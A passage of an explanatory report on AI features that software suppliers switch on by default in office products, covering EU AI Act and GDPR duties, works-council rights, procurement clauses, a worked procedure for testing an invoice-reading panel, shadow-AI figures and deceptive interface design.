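The guidelines are a draft, published for consultation in May 2026, and even a final version would not bind the courts. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they strongly indicate the approach the Commission will take and expects national authorities to follow.

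### Whose high-risk system is it?

A general-purpose assistant has no single use, so its legal class depends on what its supplier says it is for. Under the draft guidelines, if a supplier presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes them. Ruling out hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows a recruiter using the product. The supplier then has to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

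Read literally, this means that an office that only summarised invoices with such an assistant might also owe the Act's deployer duties, because they apply to deployers of high-risk *systems*. The Commission probably does not intend this, but the general part of the draft does not address it. Suppliers can avoid this result by clearly excluding hiring and staff assessment in everything they publish.

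That would leave the employer worse off if someone used the assistant for hiring anyway. Under Article 25, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's obligations. The employer would need technical documentation, a quality management system and a *conformity assessment*, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A 40-person accounts office could not realistically do any of this for an assistant it did not build and can't inspect.

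The original supplier normally has to help a new provider. Since July, the Act has specified that this help includes documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But a supplier does not have to help if it has clearly stated that its product must not become a high-risk system.

It is unclear whether typing "rank these applicants" changes a system's intended purpose. One could argue that a single request is misuse and that only an established practice changes the purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they clarify this, an employer has good reason to use its staff notice to forbid ranking applicants with a general assistant, and to buy a tool made for hiring if it wants software to do that.

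### Oversight and notice

From December 2027, Article 26 will require an employer that uses high-risk AI for hiring or staff assessment to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Under Article 14, the supplier must build a system that people can oversee. In the accounts office, the manager has the authority to reject a shortlist, but nobody has trained her to judge one, and she would need time to read some of the applications that the assistant left out.

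She would at least get better information than she had about the invoice panel. The supplier's instructions must give the system's accuracy, the circumstances likely to reduce it, and how people should oversee the system. The employer must follow those instructions and monitor how the system works. It must keep the automatic records under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If the employer has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

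An employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. Job applicants are not yet workers, but a separate paragraph of Article 26 requires the employer to inform people when the AI makes or helps make decisions about them. Neither rule lets the people informed veto the system's use.

The duty to inform workers beforehand is hard to meet when a feature is switched on by default. Suppose an update in 2028 adds a performance score beside each clerk's name in the manager's software. If the manager first learns of the feature by seeing the scores, she has had no chance to tell the clerks beforehand. To comply, an employer has to read the supplier's notice, work out that the feature is high-risk, and either inform staff within the opt-out window or keep the feature off until it has informed them.

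### How an update can bring the duties into force

The Act's high-risk rules apply to a tool already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union clarified in July that the relevant date is when the supplier first put that type and model on the EU market, so a customer who starts using it in 2029 can still be exempt. The exemption covers deployers as well as suppliers, so a private employer with an old ranking tool might have no duties under Article 26, although the ban on inferring emotions would still apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

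This exemption suits machines that leave the factory finished better than it suits office software. Replacing the model behind a ranking feature could alter which applicants it prefers, so it looks like a significant change in design, but a supplier might call it routine maintenance. If it does count as a significant change, the employer would have to appoint an overseer, keep records and inform staff because of an update that nobody in the office noticed. Only the supplier knows enough about the design to say when such a change has happened, so an employer would do well to ask for a written answer.

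### Data protection: the risk, the default and the subcontractor

The AI Act does not change data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to a tool that reads invoices and email, because both contain information about people. The GDPR places its main duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A supplier that handles the data on the controller's behalf is a *processor*.

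Article 35 requires a controller to carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, particularly when the use involves new technology. In the assessment, the controller describes the use, evaluates whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and the measures to address them. The controller must review the assessment when the risk changes. A software update therefore does not automatically require a new assessment, even if it adds a feature labelled "AI".

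A feature that reads the amount from an invoice the office already stores probably adds little risk. An assistant that searches every mailbox and shared folder adds more, because it can combine facts about a person that used to be in separate files. Microsoft's extension of Copilot's personalisation to people's emails and meetings also deserves a fresh look. In guidelines from 2017, European regulators list nine warning signs and advise an assessment in most cases where two are present. The signs include innovative technology, systematic monitoring and people in a weak position to object, such as employees.

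The employer has to complete the assessment before the processing starts, but the opt-out window may be too short for that. The cautious course is to keep the feature off until the assessment is finished, as the European Parliament's IT department did.

Article 25 of the GDPR requires the controller to ensure that, by default, it uses only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This limits how much data it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can see it. In the accounts office, the supplier set the default, but the duty belongs to the employer. The missing statement of purpose is therefore a legal problem as well as a practical one, because if the office can't say what the panel is for, it will struggle to show that the panel needs to read every attachment. An assistant can lawfully be on from the first day, provided the employer has a purpose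 for it and has limited it to what that purpose requires.

The GDPR also partly addresses whether silence is a decision. The supplier, as processor, may use personal data only on the documented instructions of the customer, as controller. A customer could object that it never instructed anybody to summarise its email. The supplier would reply that the contract and the tenant's settings are the instructions, and that the customer accepted both. This reply is fairly strong for a feature the contract already describes, but weaker for a new purpose the supplier chose. A processor that decides the purpose of the processing becomes legally responsible as a controller.

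Customers have a limited right to object to new subcontractors. Most suppliers have a general authorisation to use other companies as *sub-processors*, but Article 28 requires them to announce any addition or replacement and give the customer an opportunity to object. The right applies only when a new company handles the data, so it does not cover a new AI feature that the supplier runs entirely itself. It may not cover a new model from another developer either, if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and the developer never receives the data. The regulation does not specify what happens after an objection, and under many contracts the customer's only remedy is to leave.

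The accounts office may have to pass such notices on. When it runs the bakery's payroll on the bakery's instructions, it is itself a processor, and its software supplier is its subcontractor. If that supplier brings in an AI company to handle the payroll data, the bakery has a right to know in time to object. If the office doesn't read the supplier's notice, it could breach its duties to its clients.

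### Does an update need the works council's agreement?

The AI Act lets member states keep or introduce rules that protect workers better, and Germany already had a stronger one. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, a body elected by the staff, to introduce or use technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. German courts read "designed to monitor" as "capable of monitoring", so an employer can't avoid the rule by promising not to monitor anyone. In 2018 the Federal Labour Court applied the rule even to attendance records kept in an ordinary spreadsheet.

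On that reading, the rule covers an assistant that records who asked what and when, even if no manager ever opens the records. A Hamburg court reached a different result in January 2024 for ChatGPT, which employees were using in a web browser through private accounts. Their employer could not see what they typed, so it had no new means of monitoring them. A bundled assistant usually keeps its records in the employer's tenant, so the works council can have more rights over it than over a chatbot that staff signed up for themselves.

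Whether an update triggers the works council's right under section 87 depends on what it adds. A usage report that names people gives the employer new information about them, and an agent that logs each step of a clerk's work may do so too, but a better model behind an existing summary feature does not. Section 87 covers use as well as introduction, so the right can apply even if the supplier introduced the feature and the employer only left it running. Many German companies also have written agreements with their works councils about particular software. If an agreement lists the permitted functions, an update that turns on another by default could immediately put the employer in breach.

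In French companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult the elected employee committee before introducing new technology, though the committee has no veto. This assumes that the employer has a project to present, and a software update does not supply one. The sensible reading is that the project begins when the employer learns of the feature and has to decide whether to keep it off. Otherwise an employer could avoid consultation by letting the supplier switch the feature on.

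The number of employees matters in both countries. A 40-person office would be too small for the French duty. In Germany, its staff could elect a works council, since five employees are enough, but if they never have, the employer doesn't need anyone's agreement.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. It kept the GDPR's main rules when it left the EU, so a London employer faces much the same questions about impact assessments, defaults and subcontractors as one in Dublin. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it easier to take significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement, though people can still contest such a decision and ask for a person to intervene. An employer whose assistant ranks applicants unfairly can also face a discrimination claim under the Equality Act 2010. Consultation rights are weaker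 than in Germany. Staff in organisations with at least 50 employees can request an arrangement that includes consultation on substantial changes to how work is organised, but employers need not set one up unless asked.

The United States has no general federal law on how employers use AI. Federal discrimination law applies to hiring regardless of the tool, and employers with unionised workforces may have to bargain before introducing new monitoring. Some states and cities go further. New York City requires an independent bias audit and notice to candidates before an employer uses certain automated tools to score or screen them. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion. Like the EU's high-risk list, these rules depend on what the employer does with the tool. An invoice panel would not trigger them, but the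 same assistant might if a manager asked it to score job applications.

The AI Act can also apply to British and American employers, because it covers deployers outside the EU when the output of their AI "is used in the Union". Read literally, this would include an accounts office in London or Boston that sends a Dublin client a report drafted by its AI assistant. The office would then have to give its own clerks some help in understanding the tool.

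## How can an organisation turn an update back into a decision?

Most of these duties depend on someone at the firm knowing about a feature before it turns on. No office can guarantee that, because the person who reads the notices will sometimes be ill or busy. A sensible procedure therefore begins by changing the settings so that new features stay off until someone has looked at them. Reading notices, testing features and telling staff come after that.

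### Making a blank setting mean "off"

The administrator first looks for a master setting that controls any features she has made no choice about. GitHub has one for models, which she can turn off for the whole enterprise or only in organisations with stricter compliance requirements. She can also leave it on and disable particular models.

Where a product has no master setting, as is the case with many, the administrator goes through the list of AI features once and records a choice for each, including those she is happy to keep. Recording "on" for a feature that is already on protects the choice if the supplier later changes how blank settings are treated, and it shows her successor that somebody considered the feature. She should also keep a dated copy of the list outside the product, since suppliers rename settings and occasionally stop honouring them.

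Slower release channels can give an organisation more time. Microsoft lets administrators choose whether its desktop programs receive new features as soon as they are ready, once a month or twice a year. Security fixes always arrive at least monthly. Google Workspace offers a similar choice between rapid and scheduled releases. Computers on a slow channel also receive an automatic installation later if it requires a recent version of the desktop programs.

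A slow channel only postpones a feature, and it doesn't delay changes to software that runs on the supplier's own computers. If the supplier produces email summaries there, or replaces the model behind them, the office gets the change on the supplier's date whichever channel it uses. The channels may be most useful in combination. If the office manager put her own computer on the fast channel and everybody else's on the slow one, she could see some new features weeks before the clerks do.

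### Reading the notices and sorting the features

An organisation can have one named person read the supplier's notices every week, with a second person covering absences. Most notices need only a glance. Microsoft tagged its notice about the Copilot app "Major change", "User impact" and "Admin impact", and tags like these help the reader find the few notices that matter. In the same notice, Microsoft identified no compliance considerations but advised customers to review the change as appropriate for their own organisation. That advice is fair, because Microsoft can't know what an accounts office has promised its clients.

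Suppliers sometimes revise a notice, as Microsoft did with this one. The reader can therefore put the switch-on date in a calendar and reread the notice a few days before.

The reader then works out what data each new AI feature can reach and what happens if the feature is wrong. The table shows how the accounts office might sort some common features.

| Feature | What it can read | If it is wrong | What the office does |
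|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar suggestions | The open document | An awkward sentence | Records "on" |
| Email summaries | One person's mailbox | A clerk misses a client's instruction | Tries them with a few clerks |
| Search across shared files | Everything the person may open | Somebody sees the payroll | Keeps it off until the file permissions are right |
| Invoice panel | Clients' invoices | A wrong payment | Tests it on old documents, then with a few clerks |
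| An agent that makes payments | Invoices and bank details | A wrong payment that nobody saw | Keeps it off unless a partner asks for a trial |

For a product with many uses, such as Copilot, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lets government agencies either treat the whole product as one use, with safeguards suited to its riskiest part, or assess each use separately and give each an owner. A single assessment means less paperwork, but in a small office it would probably delay harmless features until there was a decision on the invoice panel, so separate assessments seem better there.

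The office needs to check file permissions before it trials any tool that searches files, because even a trial with four clerks could expose the payroll spreadsheet. It can start with the folders that hold salaries, personnel records and bank details, and look for anything shared with the whole company.

Before a feature reaches everyone, staff get a notice that covers its known faults and the tasks it must not do. The owner also sets a review date, perhaps three months ahead. The review should happen sooner if the model changes or the feature becomes able to act without approval.

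### Twenty-eight days' notice at the accounts office

Suppose the supplier gives the accounts office 28 days' notice of the invoice panel, and this time the office manager opens the notice on the first day. She may not be able to try the panel during those 28 days, but she can use the time to make sure it stays off and to prepare a test.

| When | What somebody does | Who |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Records the panel as off and saves a copy of the notice | Office manager |
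| Days 2–7 | Writes down what the panel would be for, and checks whether any client's contract forbids AI | Office manager |
| Days 8–21 | Collects 300 ordinary invoices and 40 credit notes from last year, and checks the ledger amounts against the originals | Senior clerk |
| Day 27 | Opens the notice again in case the date or terms have changed | Office manager |
| Day 29, and a week later | Looks at a clerk's screen to confirm that the panel is still off | Office manager |
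| The next two weeks | Turns the panel on for one test mailbox and runs the 340 documents through it | Senior clerk |
| Two weeks after that | Use the panel for real invoices, if it passed the first test | Four clerks |
| At the end | Decides, and signs a one-page record | A partner |

If the supplier's only switch covers the whole office, the senior clerk can turn on the panel one Saturday, run the documents and turn it off before Monday.

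The old documents are necessary because a live trial would contain too few credit notes. Credit notes make up 2% of the office's documents, so four clerks handling a tenth of the work would see about four credit notes in a fortnight. They would probably notice if the panel misread most of them, but they could easily miss a fault that affected one in ten. With 40 credit notes, the chance of seeing such a fault at least once is over 98%.

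The manager should set the pass marks before anyone sees the results, because a few errors are easy to excuse in a tool that looks impressive. If the panel is wrong on 2% of invoices, the office is worse off than with no panel unless the clerks catch at least three-quarters of its mistakes, so the office wants to be fairly sure that the panel's error rate is below 2%.

A reasonable rule is to refuse the panel if it gets three or more of the 300 ordinary invoices wrong. A panel with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 6% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.4% would pass about 88% of the time. A stricter rule would admit fewer bad panels but reject more good ones.

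Credit notes need a different rule. Telling clerks to open every credit note wouldn't work, because a clerk who sees only an amount due in the panel doesn't know that the attachment is a credit note. An email filter could move messages containing the words "credit note" to a separate folder, though it would miss some scanned documents. The office should refuse the panel if it misreads any credit note that the filter misses.

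As an invented example, suppose the panel gets one of the 300 ordinary invoices wrong in the test, which is a pass, but shows 31 of the 40 credit notes as bills. The filter finds 37 of the 40, and the panel shows two of the remaining three as bills. Two in 40 is only a rough guide, but with 1,000 credit notes a year, about 50 would look like bills and nobody would have a reason to open them.

The partner refuses the panel, although it did well on ordinary invoices. The manager leaves the setting off, tells the supplier why, and asks whether the panel could show what type of document it has read. She schedules a review in three months. If the supplier makes that change, the senior clerk can rerun the same 340 documents in an afternoon.

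### If the panel passes

A good result on old documents would show that the panel works well, but not that the clerks catch its mistakes. To test the clerks, the manager could take screenshots of 100 invoices with the panel beside them and change the amount shown in ten of the panels. If four clerks each check the whole set, they have 40 chances between them to catch an error, and missing more than ten would put them below the three-quarters they need. The test would overstate how well they do in ordinary work, because they know it is a test and one panel in ten is wrong, so the office would have reason to want a score well above three-quarters.

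The UK business department's Copilot trial used a diary to collect reports of accuracy on each task. This is worth copying in the fortnight of real use, because an average across all tasks can hide the one the tool does badly. The trial relied on volunteers and had a low response rate, but the accounts office can avoid both problems by drawing the four clerks' names at random and counting errors from the ledger. The trial is little help in deciding how much training people need before they check well, because it compared tasks rather than kinds of training.

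The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix 3* recommends that government agencies run small trials to find risks before committing to significant spending and contracts. An office whose subscription already includes the panel has no purchase to delay, but it can still use a small trial to find risks before 40 people have changed how they work.

A partner should sign because a partner can accept a risk on the clients' behalf and can lower the clerks' quota if checking takes longer than expected. The office manager can't lower the quota without permission, and she ran the test, so she would be approving her own work. If the partner says yes, the page records the owner, the restriction to ordinary invoices and the review date. A clerk who pays from the panel as instructed can then show that someone else decided to allow it.

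### A working method that made things worse

Adding steps to people's work can also do harm. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. All of them had Copilot, and the researchers varied how they worked with it.

The researchers put the employees into 194 pairs and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the company. Half of the pairs could work however they liked. The others had to follow a method called Create-Out-Loud, in which they met on a video call, talked the plan through, and had Copilot write the first draft from the transcript. The researchers thought people without such guidance might use AI as little more than a search engine.

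Pairs without a set method scored an average of 15.6 points out of 22 for their plans, compared with 10.7 for pairs with one. They were also less likely to fail to produce a plan: 4 of 97 pairs did, compared with 26 of 97 pairs with a set method.

The size of the gap is uncertain. The free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon, so tiredness may explain part of it, though the gap is nearly three times the largest time-of-day effects the researchers found in earlier work. An AI model graded the plans and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the free pairs wrote more. Adjusting for length reduced the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. People who graded a sample of the plans also favoured the free pairs. All the researchers work for Microsoft, but the finding that a recommended way of using Copilot failed does not obviously serve the company.

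The method seems to have failed partly because people couldn't carry it out. Of the 165 people in that group whom the researchers could classify, 77 never managed to meet their partner online, 51 met but did not use Copilot together, and 37 did what the method required. Even the pairs that followed the method scored well below the free pairs, perhaps because talking left less time for writing and because Copilot had no information about the company beyond what they had said aloud.

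Farach and colleagues measured the quality of plans, not whether people caught errors, so their result is not a reason against checking invoices. It does suggest that any new rule should be simple enough to follow on a busy day. Typing the amount before looking at the panel is one step that a clerk can do alone. A rule that two clerks must discuss every doubtful invoice would probably fail in the first week, as the video calls did.

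Asking participants would not have revealed the problem. In a survey after the task, the pairs with the set method rated the experience 3.5 out of 5 and the free pairs rated it 3.4, a difference that could easily be chance. So even if the four clerks tell the office manager that the trial went well, she still needs to look at the ledger.

The experiment also tested two kinds of training, given before a second task that people did alone. One group learned how Copilot's features work. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it context and responding to its drafts. Farach and colleagues found no clear difference in average scores. More of the second group got full marks, 77% compared with 62%, but the researchers chose that cut-off after seeing how many people had reached the top of the scale. More than half of the second group submitted nothing. This is weak evidence for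 "thought partner" training. An accounts office might hesitate over it anyway, since clerks who think of the panel as a partner may be less likely to question its figures.

### What governments ask of their suppliers

A 40-person office can turn a feature off, but it can't make the supplier give proper warning. Governments buy enough software to ask for that warning, but their guidance has been slow to deal with AI that suppliers add to ordinary office products.

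*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (OMB, 2025), a White House budget office memorandum known as M-25-22, advises federal agencies to consider, where relevant, requiring suppliers to notify them before adding AI features to anything under contract. It also encourages them to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. When agencies evaluate a system independently, they must use their own data, which the supplier should not be able to see. The memorandum covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, and older contracts that agencies have extended after that date. The OECD (2026) added it to its database of AI policies in May 2026, and it appears to still be in force.

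But M-25-22 exempts ordinary commercial products with built-in AI, and gives the word processor as an example. Agencies decide whether a product is exempt by asking whether it is widely available to the public and has substantial purposes besides AI. An email program with a bundled assistant would usually meet both conditions. The advice on notice therefore seems to leave out the products where office workers are most likely to encounter AI that nobody chose.

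A contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, partly fills this gap. It took effect on 19 October 2026. The June draft had a similar exemption for common commercial products (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause expressly covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026), and the government may suspend use of the AI at any time.

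The law firm Wiley reports in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides conflicting terms that a user accepts by clicking, so a supplier could not rely on the kind of terms that bind a small office. The clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. It does not apply where the government neither requires nor uses the AI and the AI does not process government data. An assistant that summarises an agency's email by default would seem to be covered, even if no official asked it for anything. The clause is still provisional, since GSA plans a formal rulemaking with another round of comments.

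Suppliers must also make reasonable efforts to let agencies test a new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days if the change is major, or 15 if it is minor, as Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. When a change makes the AI less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the supplier must report it within seven days of identifying the problem. By then an agency may have used the worse version for weeks. If another company retires the underlying model, the supplier need only pass on the warning within five business days and do its best to arrange access to the successor.

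These provisions cover changes to AI that an agency already has. M-25-22 advises agencies to ask for notice of *new* features, but it exempts most office software. An agency that also wants notice of new features in its email program would have to write that requirement into its own contract.

Zava recommends copying the structure of the GSA clause into private contracts, without assuming that the customer has GSA's bargaining power. A small office could at least ask at renewal how long it will have to test a new model. It also needs test documents, because a 30-day window is of little use without them. The accounts office's 340 documents would do, provided it keeps them in its own files. OpenAI scheduled its online evaluation tool to close on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic was due to retire one of its Claude models. A customer who relied on the tool to compare models might have had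 to replace the tool and the model at the same time.

Australia gives agencies more of the work. The current version of its policy, which provides for a named owner for each AI use, took effect on 15 December 2025 (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025). The Digital Transformation Agency (2025) recognises in its guidance on public AI tools that they can arrive as "features embedded in other digital services". The Digital Transformation Agency's *Human-centred values*, part of its guidance on impact assessments, asks agencies to state what review and acceptance testing they will apply when a system changes, so an agency that answers properly has a plan before an update arrives.

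None of this binds the supplier directly, as the law firm Maddocks points out, and standard contract terms may not deal adequately with AI in updated products. Agencies can use model clauses to pass some of the duties on to suppliers. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* notes that the clauses also work in agreements outside the government's marketplace if the buyer adapts them.

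*PPN 017*, part of the UK's purchasing guidance, gives an example similar to a bundled assistant. A public body buying a video-conferencing system thinks mainly about call quality and the number of callers. The product may also transcribe or translate meetings with generative AI, so the buyer needs to think about the meeting records too. The note suggests that buyers may wish to require suppliers to declare any AI they are likely to use in delivering a service. This helps at the time of purchase, but if an update adds transcription a year later, the declaration will be out of date unless the contract requires a new one.

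### Time, small firms and empty reviews

Reading notices takes about 14 hours a year, at eight a week and two minutes each. A full test might take 15 hours, including preparation and writing up. If comparing one document takes 30 seconds, checking 340 of them against the ledger and again against the panel takes just under six hours. The screenshot exercise takes the four clerks a little over three hours in total.

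For comparison, a panel that saved 30 seconds on each of 50,000 invoices would free about 417 hours a year. A test that takes 15 hours is easy to justify for that feature, even if the clerks still open a tenth of the invoices. It is much harder to justify for a button that two people might use, so sorting comes before testing.

A firm of five with no administrator can't do this. Turning the default off protects such a firm best, because a contractor can do it in one visit and nobody has to read every notice afterwards. The firm can then consider a feature when somebody asks for it. A contractor with 20 similar clients could also read each notice once and send them all the same short recommendation, which would spread the cost. Each client would still need to use its own documents to test any feature that touches payments. If the product has no off switch, the most a firm this small can do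 is tell staff what not to use the feature for, and consider the lack of a switch when the subscription is due for renewal.

An office can do everything on the list and still have a meaningless review. After a year of sensible features, the partner may sign each page without reading it, just as a clerk stops opening invoices when the panel is nearly always right. If the record shows that nobody has refused or limited anything for a year, that is one warning sign. The supplier's features may all have been sound, but the partner could pick one that was approved and ask to see the test results.

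MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), which draws on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, proposes that employers plant random errors to see whether people notice them, and reward those who do. A clerk checking a panel that is wrong on one invoice in 500 would find a mistake only every four hours or so. If the manager plants an error in one more invoice in every hundred, the clerk finds a mistake about every 40 minutes, and the checking no longer looks pointless.

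MIT offers this as a lesson from companies' early experience, but the summary gives no figures on how well it works. In an accounts office, there is also a risk that a planted bill nobody removes becomes a real payment. The manager would have to use an invented supplier with no bank details on file and remove the planted documents before each payment run. She should also tell the clerks that she is doing this. If they discover it, they may think she is trying to catch them out, and they have less reason to tell her about the errors they find.

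## When is it defensible to switch AI on by default?

The accounts office would need about 15 hours to test one feature properly, and a firm of five could hardly test any. A supplier can spare both firms the work by testing the feature itself and switching it on for everyone. Most people would probably be grateful if the feature were a grammar checker. Suppliers make much the same argument for switching on AI assistants by default, and parts of it are good.

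### The suppliers' case

Microsoft's notice about the Copilot app, *MC1152323* (2025), said that automatic installation "simplifies access to Copilot" and helps users discover its features. *Employees can bring Copilot from their personal Microsoft 365 plans to work* (Baroudi, 2025) defended a bolder default more fully. Baroudi, who works for Microsoft, announced that people who pay for Copilot at home could use it on their employer's documents, even if the employer had not bought them a licence. Microsoft switched this on for business customers and left it off for US government ones.

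Baroudi mainly argues that employees bring their own AI to work anyway, and that Copilot is "a safer alternative" to other tools they might bring. When a clerk uses Copilot on a work document, Microsoft handles the text under the employer's contract and does not train its underlying models on it. Copilot can read only the open document, and the employer can audit what it did. If the clerk pastes the same document into a free chatbot, the employer gets none of these protections. An administrator who objects can block the feature for everyone or for chosen groups, and Microsoft's *Multiple account access* confirms that people with only a personal subscription then can't use Copilot on work files.

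Switching AI on by default can also make access more equal. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes people who felt they had to choose between using AI secretly and working more slowly than their colleagues. If an assistant stays off until somebody asks for it, the people who need it most may have to explain a disability to get it. Giving everyone the assistant from the first day avoids this.

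Switching a feature on by default can also save administrators' time. If 80 of every 100 customers want it, 80 administrators have to change a setting when the supplier leaves it off, but only 20 do when the supplier switches it on.

Equal access and contract protection are good reasons for an employer to give all its staff an assistant, but they don't justify the supplier deciding first. A partner at the accounts office could switch it on for everyone after a test, and the clerks would have the same access and protection. The supplier does have to decide first if the aim is to save administrators time or to get the assistant to staff sooner. Speed matters at a firm where nobody ever opens the settings page, because staff there get only what the supplier has switched on.

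Baroudi's own example also fits the argument about equality poorly. One reader commented that their organisation had disabled the feature "almost immediately", because it rewarded staff who could afford a subscription and put pressure on the others to buy one.

### Does an approved assistant reduce shadow AI?

Shadow AI is common. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI for work, more often with free public tools (70%) than with ones their employer provided (42%). IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports that 80% of American office workers use AI in their jobs, while 22% use only their employer's tools.

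Bans don't seem to work well. Canale and Soulis cite a mathematical model in which prohibition leaves the risk almost unchanged. That result depends on the model's assumptions, but the accounts of the blind and low-vision professionals suggest the same. Three of them used AI on their own laptops to get round a ban, and another, who sometimes supervises colleagues, had "turned a blind eye" to such use.

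It is much less clear that supplying an approved tool works better. Deel, which sells personnel software, has collected three recent figures from other companies' reports:

- Netskope found that the share of AI users with an employer-managed account rose to 62% over a year in which more companies introduced their own tools.
- Gartner found that 88% of employees who have an AI tool from their employer also use a personal one for work.
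- Verizon found, from network traffic, that 67% of AI users reach AI through personal accounts on company devices.

If the Netskope and Verizon figures described the same people, at least 29% would have to use both kinds of account. Many people therefore seem to add the approved tool to the one they already had. That could still be an improvement. A clerk who used to paste ten client emails a day into a free chatbot, and now pastes one, still counts towards Gartner's 88%. None of the three figures measures how much work people moved to the approved tool, or compares similar firms with and without one.

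According to Dynamic Business, Gartner advises employers to make their own tools good enough that staff don't feel the need to go elsewhere. This seems sensible, but switching a tool on doesn't improve it. A clerk who prefers another company's chatbot will probably keep using it after the employer's tool is switched on.

A bundled assistant also may not count as approved. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on critical infrastructure, lists both personal accounts and AI features inside business software as ways shadow AI enters an organisation. The accounts office's contract covers the panel, so its clients' data is better protected than it would be in a free chatbot. But the contract doesn't amount to approval to use the panel for paying invoices, and nobody in the office has given that approval.

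Suppose ten of the 40 clerks paste clients' emails into free chatbots. The supplier switches on email summaries, and five of the ten stop, which halves the number of people sending client data to companies the office has no contract with. But all 40 clerks now see AI summaries, including 30 who had never used AI for this. The office has reduced a data risk and taken on a new risk of error. Which matters more depends on how confidential the emails are and how often the summaries leave something out.

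### Consent, cost and the ease of going back

Mozilla's *Old habits die hard* complains that Microsoft installed the Copilot app on people's computers with "no prompt and no consent". Mozilla has an interest in the matter because its Firefox browser competes with Microsoft's Edge. The complaint is fair on behalf of the person using the computer, but less fair about the organisation, whose administrator could refuse the app. Several readers of Baroudi's post argued that such features should be off until an administrator turns them on, and a Microsoft employee replied that they could disable this one. The reply is accurate, but it doesn't address the readers' request that administrators choose before a feature is turned on.

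The customer may also pay for the feature, as Google's business customers did for Gemini. Spreading the cost over everyone can make an assistant much cheaper for those who want it, but the others cannot keep the old price by declining it.

Suppliers' best answer is that customers can easily reverse the change, which is often true of the setting itself. Microsoft has even reversed some of its own decisions. Windows Central's *Mozilla accuses Microsoft dark patterns to force Copilot on Windows 11 users* reports that the company began removing Copilot from Windows programs, starting with Notepad, the simple text editor. Mozilla credits a public backlash, and an accounts office that complains about its invoice panel can't expect to have the same effect.

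Mozilla has given Firefox a single switch that blocks every AI feature and keeps them all off after updates. Users who do nothing still get whatever Mozilla has turned on, so the switch doesn't solve the problem of defaults. But a lasting opt-out is very useful to an office manager who would otherwise have to check the same setting after every update.

Switching a feature off doesn't undo what it did while it was on, or restore the moment when someone would have asked what it was for. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Complaints about employers adopting AI too early grew steadily over that period. Reddit's users are younger and more often male and American than the public, and a complaint about early adoption could as easily be about a hasty manager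 as a software update. Still, the trend is a reason to doubt that the main problem for staff is waiting too long for AI.

### Pressure from the screen

How a feature looks can affect how strongly a default pushes people to use it. In *Imposing AI*, Beignon, Thibault and Maudet (2025) collected 90 examples of new AI features over four months, starting in September 2024, from 53 programs and apps that had previously worked without generative AI. They grouped the examples by strategy and compared the strategies with an existing list of *deceptive design patterns*, which are screen layouts that lead people to do things they might not otherwise do.

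Several of the known patterns fitted:

- *Visual prominence*: in Notion, a program for notes and documents, AI took up nearly a third of the toolbar that appears when someone selects text.
- *Nagging*: Adobe Photoshop greeted users with a pop-up about generative AI, and when they closed it, a second message suggested the same feature.
- *False hierarchy*: Snapchat kept its AI assistant above all other conversations, and users could not remove it.
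- *Bad defaults*: Notion added an "AI Summary" column to every new database. Users could delete other columns, but the menu for this one offered only "ignore".

In Notion, people could also open the assistant by accident, because it opened when they pressed the space bar, while every other command needed a slash first. A supplier that counted each opening as use would overestimate how much people liked the assistant.

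Beignon and colleagues gathered examples from their own software and from friends, colleagues and social media followers, so the sample is not representative and they do not report how common each pattern is. Some of the screens will have changed in the two years since.

They object to these designs mainly because more use of AI means more data centres, electricity and water. Their scheme classifies a default as "bad" when it goes against the user's interests, and they judge this partly on environmental grounds. A reader who doesn't share that reasoning could agree that Notion made its summary column hard to remove and still find the column useful.

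They also say that the patterns are "not deceptive per se", because users know that they are using AI. But they collected only features labelled as AI, so they would have missed the accounts office's panel, which the clerks took for ordinary software. Hiding the AI altogether seems closer to deception than a colourful button does.

### Microsoft's hidden plan

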